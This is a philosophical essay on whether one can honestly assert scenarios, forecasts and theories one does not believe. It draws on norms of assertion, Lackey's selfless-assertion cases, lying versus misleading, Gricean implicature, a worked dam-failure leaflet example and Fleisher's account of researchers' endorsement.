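# Honest assertion of scenarios and threat models one does not believe

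## What it is to assert, suppose or accept something

People often put forward claims and scenarios that they do not believe or think unlikely. A teacher may teach what the evidence supports although she is privately unconvinced, and a researcher may defend a theory she would not bet on. An epidemiologist may publish a projection of the deaths that would occur if nobody responded to an epidemic, knowing that people will respond. Advocates in the debate about artificial intelligence describe in detail how machines could kill everyone, sometimes while thinking a different danger more probable. Much of this work is honest, but some of it misleads, and the people doing it do not always notice when it does.

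In the philosophy of language, to *assert* something is to say it in a way that presents it as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. A *scenario* is a detailed description of one way events could go, whereas a *forecast* is a statement of what the speaker expects to happen or how probable an event is. A *conditional forecast* is a statement of what would happen if some condition held, even an improbable one. A *worst case* is the most harmful outcome that someone thinks worth planning for, and a *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, and by what steps.

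An engineer might use the sentence "the dam fails in March" in three settings. First, she reports it to her director after reading the seepage measurements. Second, she opens an emergency drill with it, so that the people in the room have something to respond to. Third, she prints it above a map of the flooded valley in a leaflet for households downstream, because a failure during the snowmelt is the most harmful case her office plans for. The sentence means the same thing each time, but she believes it only when she reports to her director. When she writes the leaflet, she thinks the chance of a March failure is about one in two hundred.

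### Assertion and its sincerity condition

The logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that someone who utters an "if" sentence asserts the whole conditional and leaves open whether the "if" part is true. An engineer who says "if the dam fails in March, the lower town floods" has not asserted that the dam will fail. Wording alone is a poor guide to force, though. Donald Davidson pointed out that no conventional sign could guarantee that a sentence is an assertion, because liars, jokers and actors would use the same sign.

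On an old and still popular account, someone who asserts something expresses a belief. Belief is then the *sincerity condition* of assertion, the state of mind that asserting expresses. Liars assert things too, so a speaker can express a belief she does not have. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed that a speaker expresses a belief when she intends her hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think she has it.

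The best evidence for a tie between asserting and believing is a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s. "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining" sounds absurd, yet it could easily be true, since people often fail to believe true things. Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it, so the second half of the sentence conflicts with what she implied by saying the first. This suggests a rough test for whether the engineer is asserting something, which is whether she can add that she doesn't believe it without sounding absurd. Her director would wonder why she told him "the dam fails in March, but I don't believe it will", whereas she could open the drill with "the dam fails in March", add that nobody expects it to, and carry on with the drill.

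Asserting a claim also makes the speaker answerable for it. C. S. Peirce, the American pragmatist, thought that an asserter makes herself liable to social or moral penalties if the claim turns out false and she has no excuse. On Robert Brandom's account, she must defend the claim against fair challenges, and her hearers may repeat it and draw conclusions from it on her authority. The director may ask the engineer how she knows, which nobody would do at the drill, and he may order an evacuation on her word.

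### How good must one's grounds be?

Philosophers call the standard that a speaker must meet to assert something properly a *norm of assertion*. Timothy Williamson began the present debate in 1996 by arguing that one must assert something only if one knows it. Greenberg's *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* sets out Williamson's three arguments. First, "How do you know that?" is a normal reply to an assertion, which would be odd if speakers had no duty to know what they assert. Second, "It is raining but I don't know that it is" sounds about as bad as Moore's original. Third, someone who holds one ticket in a huge lottery seems wrong to say flatly "my ticket did not win" after the draw but before the announcement, however long the odds. She has excellent statistical evidence but, on the usual view, does not know that she lost.

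The rule that one should assert only what one knows is severe when applied to the future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* records Matthew Weiner's objection that people make acceptable predictions of things they do not know. Others object with cases of bad luck, such as a woman who says she has a cat at home, with every reason to think so, when burglars took it an hour earlier. Her claim is false, so she did not know it, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. Williamson replies that she broke the rule but has a good excuse.

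*The truth about assertion and retraction*, by Kneer and Marsili, reviews experiments that put such cases to ordinary speakers. John Turri told participants about Maria, a collector whose inventory wrongly lists a Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she owns one. Most answered no, which favoured norms that require assertions to be true. Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann repeated the study and asked participants what they had meant. Most had taken "should" to concern Maria's aims (she wants to give her guest a correct answer), not a rule she had to follow. When the question was reworded to concern the rule, most participants allowed the false but well-supported claim. Williamson's reply would lead one to expect participants to say that Maria had broken a rule by accident, but almost nobody chose that option. Markus Kneer found the same tolerance for false but well-supported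 claims among speakers of English, German and Japanese.

The evidence therefore tends to support a *justification norm*, on which a speaker should assert only what she has good reason to believe. Its defenders disagree on whether she must also believe it. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks she must. Jennifer Lackey requires only that the claim be reasonable for her to believe, which allows *selfless assertion*, where a speaker asserts what the evidence supports although, for reasons unrelated to evidence, she does not believe it.

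In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue for a much weaker standard. In one of their cases, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. Asked who will win, a colleague answers "It'll be Claire." That seems fine to say, although her chance is only one in four. They explain this by saying that speakers balance accuracy against informativeness. "Claire" is more likely to be wrong than "Somebody will win", but it tells the listener something useful. How much accuracy a speaker needs depends on the setting, and a witness under oath needs much more. Mandelkern and Dorst keep the rule that one should say what one believes, but they think belief is as weak as assertion, little more than one's best guess about the question.

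In another of their cases, ninety-eight guests have accepted an invitation, and each has an independent one per cent chance of not turning up. The probability that all of them come is 0.99^98, or about 37 per cent, yet "ninety-eight" is still a good answer when someone asks how many are coming. The same arithmetic applies to a scenario with many steps, where every step can be close to certain even though the scenario as a whole will probably not happen.

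The weak view helps scenario writers who publish the likeliest of many unlikely stories, but not those who publish a story far less likely than the alternatives. Suppose the engineer were sure that the dam would fail this year and gave March 30 per cent, more than any other month. Asked when it will fail, she could answer "in March" and meet Mandelkern and Dorst's standard. Her leaflet does not meet it, because her best guess there is that the dam will hold.

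Mandelkern and Dorst observe that a speaker can stand by a claim while admitting she is less than certain of it, but not while admitting she disbelieves it. If she says that John will bring Indian food and, when asked whether she thinks so, replies "No, of course not", she will baffle everyone by adding that she stands by what she said. They also suggest that a speaker must act as if she were absolutely certain while asserting something, but may admit her doubts in the next sentence. They acknowledge that they cannot say why such a rule exists. If it does, a scenario's unhedged sentences are poor evidence of its author's confidence, though readers may well treat them as evidence.

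Greenberg doubts that assertion has a special norm. Asserting is an action, and in his view careless assertion is wrong simply because people should not act on badly founded beliefs. His account covers only sincere assertions; an insincere one is wrong, if it is wrong, because it deceives. On this view, a person who presents something she disbelieves has broken no rule specific to speech, so we have to ask whether she is deceiving anyone.

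### Supposing, conjecturing, hedging and accepting

When the engineer opens the drill, she is *supposing* that the dam fails, which means taking that claim for granted for a while to see what follows. She doesn't need to give anyone evidence that the dam will fail, but she does need to be careful about what she says would follow. Those statements are conditional forecasts, and she is asserting them. If she announces that the water reaches the school in twenty minutes when her own model gives two hours, she misinforms the people in the room, even though the failure itself is only supposed.

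A *conjecture* or guess is closer to assertion, because the speaker puts the claim forward as a candidate for the truth, though with less support. *Hedges* such as "I think" and "probably" lower the speaker's commitment by degrees. They also give the hearer information. As Mandelkern and Dorst note, a person who says "I think the bank is open" conveys that she does not know, whereas "it's open" lets the hearer suppose that she does. "I warn you that" does not lower the speaker's commitment. According to John Searle and Daniel Vanderveken, whoever warns that something is so also asserts it, and so takes on all of an asserter's commitments. The verb in the warning therefore matters. "We warn you that the dam fails in March" and "we warn you that the dam could fail in March" are both warnings, but the engineer believes only the claim in the second.

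A person can also adopt a claim as a premise for reasoning or acting, whether or not she believes it. Philosophers call this *acceptance*. L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which arises involuntarily, and acceptance as a policy that people can choose. Michael Bratman added that acceptance can be limited to one setting. Someone planning a building may accept, for the budget, that every cost will come in at the top of its range, but decline to bet on it. Robert Stalnaker made acceptance part of a theory of conversation. The *common ground* is the set of claims that people take for granted for the purposes of their conversation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that they need only accept these claims, not believe them. An undisputed assertion adds its content to the common ground, but so does an assumption or a conjecture.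 The common ground includes no record of how each claim was added, so an hour into the flood drill everyone is reasoning from the flood as they would from a fact.

### Lying and misleading

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a traditional definition of lying with four conditions. A liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner who thinks his comrade is hiding elsewhere tells his interrogators that the comrade is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. Under this definition, novelists, actors and the engineer running the drill do not lie, because they do not intend anyone to believe their statements.

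Many philosophers now reject the fourth condition. They often cite a frightened witness who gives false testimony about a criminal with no hope or wish that anyone in court will believe it, yet seems to be lying. Andreas Stokke's *Lying and Asserting* (2013) counts him as a liar by defining a lie as an assertion of something the speaker believes false. As Marsili (2021) explains the definition, the speaker says something, proposes by saying it to make it common ground, and believes it false. This does not require deceiving anyone. Keiser (2020), in *The Limits of Acceptance*, objects that "assertion" and the "official" common ground remain too unclear for anyone to check what Stokke's account predicts, and Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) deny that barefaced lies like the witness's are assertions at all. Lackey tries to keep deception in the definition by counting any attempt to conceal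 information as deceptive, but Fallis (2015) replies that barefaced lies do not deceive in any plausible sense.

Someone who publishes a scenario she does not believe may be lying even if she never meant anyone to believe it. Under the traditional definition, the lack of that intention means she has not lied, but under Stokke's she avoids lying only if she did not assert the scenario.

Thomas Carson thinks a liar need only believe that her statement is probably false, and Seana Shiffrin counts even agnostics as liars if they assert without qualification. These standards conflict with the usual practice in the office lottery. The colleague who answers "Claire" thinks Claire will probably lose, so she lies by Carson's standard but speaks properly by Mandelkern and Dorst's. Carson's standard seems too strict for a casual guess among colleagues who all know the odds, but about right for a public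 body whose readers don't know them.

To *mislead* is to lead someone to a false belief, possibly by saying only true things. In Stokke's example from *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*, Dennis is going to a party and does not want Rebecca to come. When she asks whether he is going, he lies if he says no, but only misleads her if he says "I have to work", which is true of the hours before the party. American perjury law also distinguishes lying from misleading. Samuel Bronston, asked at a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. He had also had a large personal account, but the Supreme Court held that a true but misleading answer is not perjury.

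Stokke adds that the same words can be a lie or merely misleading, depending on the question they answer. Doris once insulted her boss, Sean, at a party; they stayed friends, and she later lost her job in a round of cuts. William, her resentful ex-husband, says that she insulted Sean at a party. This is a lie if he is answering "Why did Doris lose her job?" but true and misleading if he is answering "How is Doris's relationship with Sean?" A speaker who merely misleads can also retreat afterwards ("I just meant I have to work now"), while a liar cannot.

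How to understand the engineer's sentence also depends on the question it answers. It is an assertion if the question is "What is going to happen?", and a lie if she disbelieves it, but it is a true answer to "What is the worst you plan for?" A leaflet that prints neither question leaves its readers to guess which one she was answering. If they guess wrong, she can say afterwards that she was only describing a scenario, but that defence should carry little weight if she could have printed the question.

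Philosophers also disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying. Saul (2012), in *Just go ahead and lie*, argues that, other things equal, it is not, and that someone intent on deceiving might as well lie, except in certain very special contexts. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* considers Saul's argument alongside that of Shiffrin, who holds that lying is distinctively wrong. No one in this exchange thinks that a deliberate deceiver is excused because each of her sentences was true.

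### How an unlabelled scenario conveys that it is likely

The British philosopher Paul Grice developed the theory of how speakers convey what they do not state. Hearers assume that a speaker is cooperating, and Grice broke cooperation down into maxims. Speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires (quantity), and should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (quality). They should also be relevant and orderly. An *implicature* is whatever a hearer must suppose in order to see the speaker as obeying these maxims. In the standard example, a person who is asked where John spends the summer answers "somewhere in Canada". She conveys that she does not know the exact place, because a cooperative speaker would have named it if she could.

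A householder can apply the same reasoning to the leaflet when it has no label or probability. She assumes that the dam authority would not print something irrelevant to her. The sentence names March, and by Quality a speaker needs evidence for a detail like that, so the engineers presumably have grounds for it. If the chance were one in two hundred, that figure would have been the most useful thing to tell her, and by Quantity they would have included it. Each step is reasonable, but she wrongly concludes that the failure is likely.

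The inference is weakest where it relies on relevance. A cooperative authority might mention a flood because it would be terrible, not only because it is probable. A heading such as "What to do in an emergency" supplies that explanation, and a reader who takes it in no longer needs to suppose that the flood is likely. The engineer can also cancel the implicature outright by printing the odds. Vividness and detail strengthen the implicature, because a reader looks for a reason why somebody went to so much trouble over March. Grice's theory describes what a reader may reasonably infer, but not how many readers actually infer it or whether they notice a label at all.

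### Four things a presenter may be committed to

"Does she believe it?" is too blunt a question to ask of someone presenting a scenario. She may be committed to any of four claims:

- that the scenario is **possible**: nothing known rules it out;
- that it is **likely**, given the evidence;
- that it **deserves preparation**;
- that she herself **believes** it will happen.

Saying that a harm is possible commits the speaker to less than saying that it is likely. Whether the harm is worth preparing for depends on the stakes as well as the odds. In the simplest model, a precaution is worth its cost when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, exceeds that cost. Suppose sirens cost one million and would prevent 400 million of losses if the dam failed. If the chance of failure is one in 200, they prevent two million of losses on average, so the town should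 buy them. They remain worth buying unless the chance falls below one in 400. So the engineer can sincerely urge people to prepare for a flood she is nearly sure will not come.

| Setting | Possible | Likely | Deserves preparation | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the director | yes | yes | yes, if anything can still help | yes |
| Drill | usually | no | yes, by her choice of exercise | no |
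| Leaflet without a label | yes | readers may infer it | yes | readers may infer it |
| Leaflet with the odds printed | yes | no | yes | no |

The entries in the drill's row come from the decision to hold the drill, because supposing something does not commit anyone even to thinking it possible. Engineers sometimes suppose an impossible load to see which part would fail first. The row for the unlabelled leaflet is troublesome because readers will attribute four commitments to the engineer, who holds only two of them and may not have noticed that she was conveying the others.

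Likelihood and belief deserve separate columns because someone can believe a claim she thinks unlikely, or not believe one she thinks well supported. The lottery colleague believes, in Mandelkern and Dorst's weak sense, that Claire will win, but knows that it is unlikely. A researcher may give a theory her *endorsement*, which commits her to defend and develop it but doesn't require her to believe it, while thinking its chances poor. A teacher can sincerely tell her class that a claim is well supported while being unable to believe it herself.

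## The teacher who teaches what she does not believe

Stella is a fourth-grade teacher and a devout Christian. She has believed in creationism since early childhood and thinks evolutionary theory is false. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and admits that she holds her view on faith. She does not think she should impose her religion on her pupils, and she sees it as her duty to teach whatever the evidence best supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she doesn't believe it.

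Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, uses Stella to argue that a speaker can properly assert something she neither knows nor believes. A selfless assertion, in her sense, meets three conditions:

1. The speaker does not believe the claim, for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence.
2. She is aware all the same that the available evidence supports it very well.
3. She asserts it because of that evidence.

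Two other cases resemble Stella's. Sebastian is a paediatrician who knows that all the research shows no link between vaccines and autism. His daughter was diagnosed with autism soon after a vaccination, and in his grief he stopped believing that there is no link. He suspects that his doubt comes from the shock, and when two parents ask him about the rumours, he tells them that there is no connection. Martin, whose parents were racists, serves on the jury in the trial of a black man accused of raping a white woman. The prosecution's case is flimsy, but Martin can't shake the feeling that the man is guilty, and he puts this down to the racism he still harbours. When a childhood friend asks him outside the courthouse whether the man did it, Martin says no.

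Most philosophers hold that nobody knows a thing without believing it, so Stella does not know that humans evolved. If she has still done nothing wrong as an asserter, the norm of assertion can't require knowledge or belief. The qualification "as an asserter" matters because everyone agrees that people should sometimes say what they don't know, as when someone shouts "that's your train" on a guess because the stranger beside her may miss it. Lackey makes the stronger claim that Stella is not open to criticism in any relevant sense. Stella's fault lies in how she forms her beliefs, while her pupils get reliable information from her. Ferreira Filho (2025) builds on this point in *From objections to KNA to a case for a hearer-centered norm*, arguing that when an audience needs a reliable source, a speaker who insists on matching her words to her private beliefs can become a liability. A journalist,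 for example, should report the facts whatever she thinks of them.

Lackey's own norm has two parts. It must be reasonable for the speaker to believe the claim, and she must assert it at least partly for that reason. *Against selfless assertions* (Milić 2016) discusses a case by the philosopher McKinnon that shows why the second part matters. Norbert also teaches biology and disbelieves in evolution, but he thinks there is no evidence for it. He teaches it because his job requires him to. McKinnon judges his assertion improper, and the second part of Lackey's norm seems to rule it out too, although Milić reads her as permitting it.

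Moore's puzzle is a problem for this norm. It is reasonable for Stella to believe that humans evolved, and also reasonable for her to believe that she doesn't believe it, so the norm lets her tell the class "humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it". To block this, Lackey adds that speakers should not assert something if they can reasonably expect it to mislead in the context. Pupils who heard the whole sentence would be confused or invent a false explanation for it. McGlynn (2008), in *Lackey on Moore's Paradox*, objects that this assumes what it was supposed to explain. The pupils would be confused because the sentence sounds absurd, and Lackey has not explained why it does.

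Willard-Kyle explains this better in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*. On his view, people should assert only what they are in a position to know, which is roughly what someone with the same evidence but a different psychology could know. Sebastian is in a position to know that vaccines don't cause autism, and also that he doesn't believe this. But he can't know both at once, because if he came to know the first, he would believe it. This accounts for the absurdity of asserting both together without requiring speakers to believe what they say.

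### Perhaps she does believe it

The simplest way to defend the knowledge norm is to argue that Stella and Sebastian do believe what they say. In *Selfless Assertions*, Turri presented their stories to American residents recruited online. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, whether the speaker believed the claim, or in other versions whether he knew it or recognised it. They then rated whether he should say it. Turri left Lackey's statement that the speaker does not believe the claim out of the first three experiments, to see how people read the story without it, and restored it in the fourth.

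| Experiment | Participants | Story and question | Agreed that the speaker believes, knows or recognises it | Agreed that the speaker should say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | Doctor; does he believe or know it "at least on some level"? | 89% | 84% |
| 2 | 51 | Doctor; same questions without "at least on some level" | 73% | 67% |
| 3 | 150 | Teacher; "at least on some level" | 81% | 87% |
| 4 | 50 | Doctor, with his disbelief stated; "at least on some level" | 80% (believes), 74% (knows) | 76% |

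Turri concludes that people naturally see selfless asserters as ordinary speakers who know what they are talking about, so the cases end up supporting the knowledge norm.

Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, replies that Lackey stipulated that Stella doesn't believe in evolution and never asked readers to judge whether she does. Participants in the first three experiments did not read that stipulation, and most of those in the fourth overrode it. A proper test would need people who accept that the speaker lacks the belief and then judge what he says. Only about ten of the fifty participants in the fourth experiment accepted this, and Turri does not report their verdict separately. Participants also read that Sebastian "does not believe that there is no connection", a double negative that is easy to misread, and a man can fail to believe something outright while still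 believing it on some level. Gaszczyk (2019), in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions*, calls the study defective and incomplete. Moral views are another confound, since 82 per cent of the people who read about Stella thought it would be bad not to tell children that humans evolved, and the worse they thought it, the more firmly they agreed that she should tell them.

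One of Turri's results supports him more than his critics allow. In the two experiments on the doctor, Sebastian, that did not mention his disbelief, the less people thought he believed or knew the claim, the less they thought he should say it. The correlations were strong (0.65 and 0.57), though they may only reflect participants' habit of giving high or low ratings throughout, and the correlation for Stella was much weaker (0.26). Still, the result leaves open that many people would want a doctor who had truly lost the belief to make a more qualified statement.

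In the experiments, most participants credited Sebastian with the belief even after the story had denied it. Stella's pupils have heard no such denial, so they will almost certainly think, wrongly, that she believes in evolution, and she has let them think it. This probably does no harm in a biology lesson, because the pupils are there to learn about humans, not about Stella.

### Speaking for a profession

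When a copywriter writes "this toothpaste will freshen your breath", the company is making the assertion, not the copywriter. Several defenders of the knowledge norm say that Stella is likewise a mouthpiece for science education, which does know that humans evolved. In his version of this defense, which Willard-Kyle quotes, Ernest Sosa distinguishes asserting something in one's own person from asserting it as the occupant of a role.

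This is right about many speakers. Groups can make assertions and lie, and Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, tries to define when they do. When a press officer reads out a ministry's finding, the ministry is answerable for it, and her private opinion hardly matters as long as her listeners can tell whose finding it is. Lackey's defence against the mouthpiece reply is weak. She argues that anyone who denies that Stella asserts must think assertion requires belief, and that this view is absurd because liars assert things. But as Tebben points out, Stella's lack of belief isn't the only thing that sets her apart from ordinary speakers, since she is also teaching a class.

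Removing the speaker's role is a better test of the mouthpiece objection. When a reader raised the objection, McGlynn pointed to Martin, who has finished his work as a juror by the time he meets his friend. Willard-Kyle has Sebastian overhear two parents talking in the street and tell them that vaccines don't cause autism. He then supposes that Sebastian isn't a doctor, just a man who has studied the research carefully. The remark still seems proper. One could call Sebastian an informant about vaccines, but if that counts as a role, then everyone who asserts anything has one, and appealing to roles no longer explains what is special about Stella.

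Tebben adds the case of Bruno, who is depressed and convinced that only sorrow awaits him, but knows that his illness produces this conviction. He considers his loving family and stable job and, trying to tell his wife the truth, says that he has a happy future. He speaks only for himself. His case is less clear-cut than Sebastian's, though, because his wife presumably also wants to know what he feels. Milić raises the same problem about Martin. If the friend is asking for Martin's own opinion, then "no" is a lie about that opinion, however good the evidence for the man's innocence. Whether Martin lied therefore depends largely on whether the friend was asking about the crime or about Martin's opinion, and the story leaves this unclear.

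Martin Montminy concedes more to Stella's critics. He thinks she breaks the rule of assertion, but rightly, because her duty to her pupils outweighs it, much as the risk of a missed train outweighs the rule for the person shouting on the platform. Willard-Kyle tests this with the case of Jimmy, who has good evidence that Santa Claus doesn't exist but can't quite stop believing in him, perhaps because he is afraid of getting no presents. When his younger brother asks, Jimmy tells him there is no Santa. Jimmy probably should have kept quiet for his brother's sake, so a duty to speak can't explain why there seems to be nothing wrong with his answer as an assertion.

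### A quieter claim than the one she utters

Milić suggests that Stella asserts only that, *according to the best available evidence*, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She believes and knows this hedged claim. His test is to ask which claim the speaker would have to defend. A man who reads "six o'clock" off a stopped watch must take it back when he learns the actual time, so he was asserting the time, not just what the watch showed. Milić thinks a teacher who is challenged need only defend the hedged claim, and could add without sounding odd that she personally prefers another account. He also offers a variant in which she asserts nothing but *presents* the unhedged claim, which commits her only to its being true according to some source.

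Listeners cannot hear a silent hedge. In *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?* (2019), Gaszczyk imagines a meteorologist who says "It is raining". Her friends may know that she always means "according to the data", but strangers within earshot don't. It is also unclear why Stella's silent hedge should be "according to the best available evidence" rather than the weaker "as far as I'm aware". If silent hedges counted, she could answer any challenge by saying she had only meant "according to the textbook", and her pupils would reasonably feel cheated. Tebben imagines Stella at home, telling her own children that humans evolved. They object that she doesn't believe it. To answer them, she has to defend evolution itself by saying that evidence, not faith, is the guide to truth on such matters.

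These objections seem decisive against hedges the speaker keeps to herself, but they don't count against saying the hedge aloud, which takes only a few words. Milić gives Martin a good answer of this kind: the evidence in court was that the man didn't do it, but Martin still thinks he did. Martin believes both parts, and his friend learns both things he might have wanted to know.

### Knowing without believing

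Tebben accepts Lackey's cases as she describes them but keeps the knowledge norm by denying that knowledge requires belief. He argues that it requires *commitment*, which resembles a debt more than a state of mind. A woman who buys a shirt on credit has to pay for it, however she feels about paying. Someone committed to a claim likewise has to reason and act as though it were true. People usually take on such a commitment by asserting the claim, so Stella becomes committed to the claim that humans evolved when she tells her class that they did. Since the claim is also true and she has good evidence for it, on his account she knows it.

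Tebben's argument that knowledge does not require belief starts from eliminative materialism, the theory that beliefs do not exist. The theory might be true, and if it were, scientists could discover this and so know something without having any beliefs. Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief can answer that a world without beliefs would also have no knowledge, so the argument is unlikely to change anyone's mind. It is also odd that Stella may not know that humans evolved until she says so. Tebben accepts this and compares her to a general who tells a private "you are now Lieutenant Smith" and knows it by saying it. But the general's words make the man a lieutenant, whereas Stella's change only her own obligations.

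The most useful part of the proposal is the example of Leroy, who surveys the evidence on a question, concludes that it shows a claim to be false, and asserts the claim anyway. Tebben grants that Leroy is as committed to his claim as Stella is to hers, but Leroy doesn't know his claim because he has no justification for it. The two therefore differ only in their evidence. If asserting something is enough to commit the speaker, Tebben's knowledge norm requires only that the claim be true and that she have good evidence for it. Willard-Kyle's norm requires much the same, and Lackey's drops the requirement of truth. On all three views, a selfless asserter is entitled to speak because of her evidence, and Leroy is not entitled to make his assertion. Willard-Kyle is less sure that Stella qualifies, because he finds it unclear whether someone with her background beliefs is in a position to know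 that evolution is true. He thinks Sebastian and Martin are more compelling cases.

### What the case permits

Stella may still be lying by Stokke's definition, which requires no intention to deceive. Gaszczyk observes that selfless assertions satisfy most of the recent definitions of lying. Lackey's later chapter, *Selfless assertions* (2018), treats this as a fault in those definitions, because selfless assertions differ importantly from lies and only an account that ties lying to deception can distinguish the two.

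Stella's case is harder to agree about than those of Sebastian and Martin, who distrust their own feelings. She thinks her faith is right, so by her own beliefs she is teaching children something false. Lackey allows that Stella may regard beliefs based on faith as fully rational, and Tebben remarks that this makes it mysterious why she would teach evolution in her own voice. He prefers a Stella who regards her creationism as a failing and wishes she could be rid of it. That version is the better model for anyone who wants to claim Lackey's permission to assert what they do not believe, because this Stella trusts the evidence more than she trusts herself.

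Suppose an official in the ministry that oversees the dam has surveyed forty engineers, and their median estimate of the chance that it fails in March is one in 200. She grew up in the lower town, and her father helped build the dam. She can't believe the risk is anywhere near that high, and she knows her disbelief comes from loyalty, not evidence. She may tell the town council flatly that the chance is one in 200. If a councillor asks whether she believes it, she should admit that she finds it hard to, explain why, and tell him to go by the survey. She could also say "the engineers we asked put it at one in 200", which she needs no special permission to say because she believes it outright.

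Her position changes if she doubts the figure because only 40 of 300 engineers replied, and those who had seen a dam fail were the most likely to reply. Her doubt is then about the evidence, so she no longer meets Lackey's first condition. She may still report the figure as the survey's result, but if she presents it as the chance of failure without saying who replied, she withholds information the council needs to judge it. In practice, people's doubts are often a mixture of the two kinds. A fair check is whether she could write hers down in a form that ought to persuade a colleague. If she could, she should tell the council.

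A second official thinks the survey is sound and agrees that a failure is remote. She wants the council to buy sirens and expects it to pay only if it is frightened, so she announces that the dam will fail in March. Like Stella, she doesn't believe what she says. But Stella sets her belief aside to follow the evidence, while this official believes what the evidence supports and tells the council the opposite. She is in Leroy's position, and she violates Lackey's norm on both counts, since it isn't reasonable to believe that the dam will fail and the evidence isn't why she says so. Her good cause doesn't make this a selfless assertion. At most it might outweigh the rule, as the train does. That would be hard to argue here, because at one in 200 the sirens are already worth their price.

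She might instead make the weaker claim that "the dam could fail in March, and the water would reach the school in two hours". She believes this, and the evidence supports it. But Lackey has an additional rule against assertions that one can expect to mislead. If she has reason to think the council will hear a prediction, she should give the odds at the same time.

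## Researchers who publish and defend claims they do not believe

In 2016 the evolutionary biologist Greger Larson and his colleagues published a paper stating that genomics and archaeology "reveal" that people domesticated dogs twice, and that dogs from East Asia later moved into Europe. Other researchers disagreed. When the journalist Ed Yong asked Larson how confident he was, he answered, "If I was being bold, I'd say it's a 7 out of 10", and added that his team lacked conclusive evidence. He kept defending the theory in later papers and interviews.

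Fleisher, in *Endorsement and Assertion*, uses Larson to set out a puzzle. At the frontier of a field, able people disagree and the evidence usually fits more than one theory. Well-confirmed theories, such as Newton's mechanics, have turned out to be false. A researcher who takes this seriously should probably not believe her own theory. But research goes better when somebody develops each serious theory and defends it against critics, and the people who do this assert their theories outright. They seem to break the rules of belief or of assertion while doing their jobs well.

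On Mandelkern and Dorst's weak account of belief, Larson's confidence of seven out of ten is more than enough for belief, and a much lower confidence would also be enough if every rival theory were less likely still. The hardest case is a researcher who defends a theory she considers less likely than a rival. Fleisher thinks she is allowed to assert that theory too.

### Endorsement

Fleisher's solution is for researchers to endorse their theories, which doesn't require believing them. A researcher who endorses a theory is ready to assert it, feels bound to defend it, reasons from it, builds her research programme on it and sticks with it through setbacks. She must not know that the theory is false, and she must be trying to help the inquiry succeed. When she places a bet or advises a government, she should rely on her credences instead of her endorsement.

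The reasons for endorsing a theory can differ from the reasons for believing it. Suppose ten laboratories study a question with two possible answers, and everyone gives the first answer a 70 per cent chance. If all ten work only on the first, nobody is developing the right answer in the other 30 per cent of cases. A laboratory that switches to the second helps the field, but the fact that nobody else is working on that answer is no evidence that it is true and, if anything, is evidence against it. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, calls such considerations *inquisitive reasons*. They also include the fact that a theory is easy to test, or that it suggests new experiments. His example of a researcher's courage is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers when the consensus was that it was false. They turned out to be right. Most people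 who defend improbable theories will turn out to be wrong, but on Fleisher's account they may have chosen just as well.

None of this allows a researcher to be relaxed about her data. Fleisher imagines a biologist, Gerry, who argues as follows:

1. If a DNA test on fossils gives a certain result, people domesticated dogs twice.
2. I ran the test, and it gave that result.
3. So people domesticated dogs twice.

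Gerry's colleagues will take the second statement on trust and build on it, so she must meet her field's full standard of evidence for it. Fleisher calls this the *evidential role* of assertion. The other two statements have an *advocacy role*, which is to start a useful argument, and for those he proposes a weaker norm, that a researcher should assert only what she rationally endorses. The norm relies on her colleagues to challenge claims they don't endorse. When Gerry says that people domesticated dogs twice, she is proposing to add the claim to the common ground. Her colleague Susan, who endorses a single domestication, must object to keep it out, and must then give Gerry reasons. Gerry expects this, so she isn't trying to get Susan to believe the claim on her word.

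Moore's puzzle arises again here because, if Gerry need not believe her theory, she should be able to say "people domesticated dogs twice, but I don't believe they did", which sounds absurd even at a biology conference. Fleisher replies that nobody could consistently believe the sentence, so it is absurd even as a private thought, and its absurdity is not evidence about the rules of assertion. He adds that Gerry has a practical reason not to say it. Her audience would give her theory less consideration if they knew she didn't believe it, just as a defence lawyer would damage her case by telling the court that she doubts her client's innocence. Fleisher says this might change if his account became widely accepted. For now, an advocate may well be persuasive partly because her colleagues assume she believes what she says.

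Critics have called endorsement insincere for this reason. Fleisher answers that being sincere means not intending to deceive, which only sometimes requires belief. Someone who says "Go home!" while secretly wanting you to stay is insincere, whatever he believes you will do. An advocate is sincere if she really endorses her theory and her audience takes her to be doing no more than that. Elizabeth Jackson objects that an advocate is spineless if she tells a conference that a theory is correct and then admits over drinks that she is about 40 per cent confident in it. The larger problem seems to be that the conference audience doesn't hear how confident she is, which would tell them more than her claim that the theory is correct.

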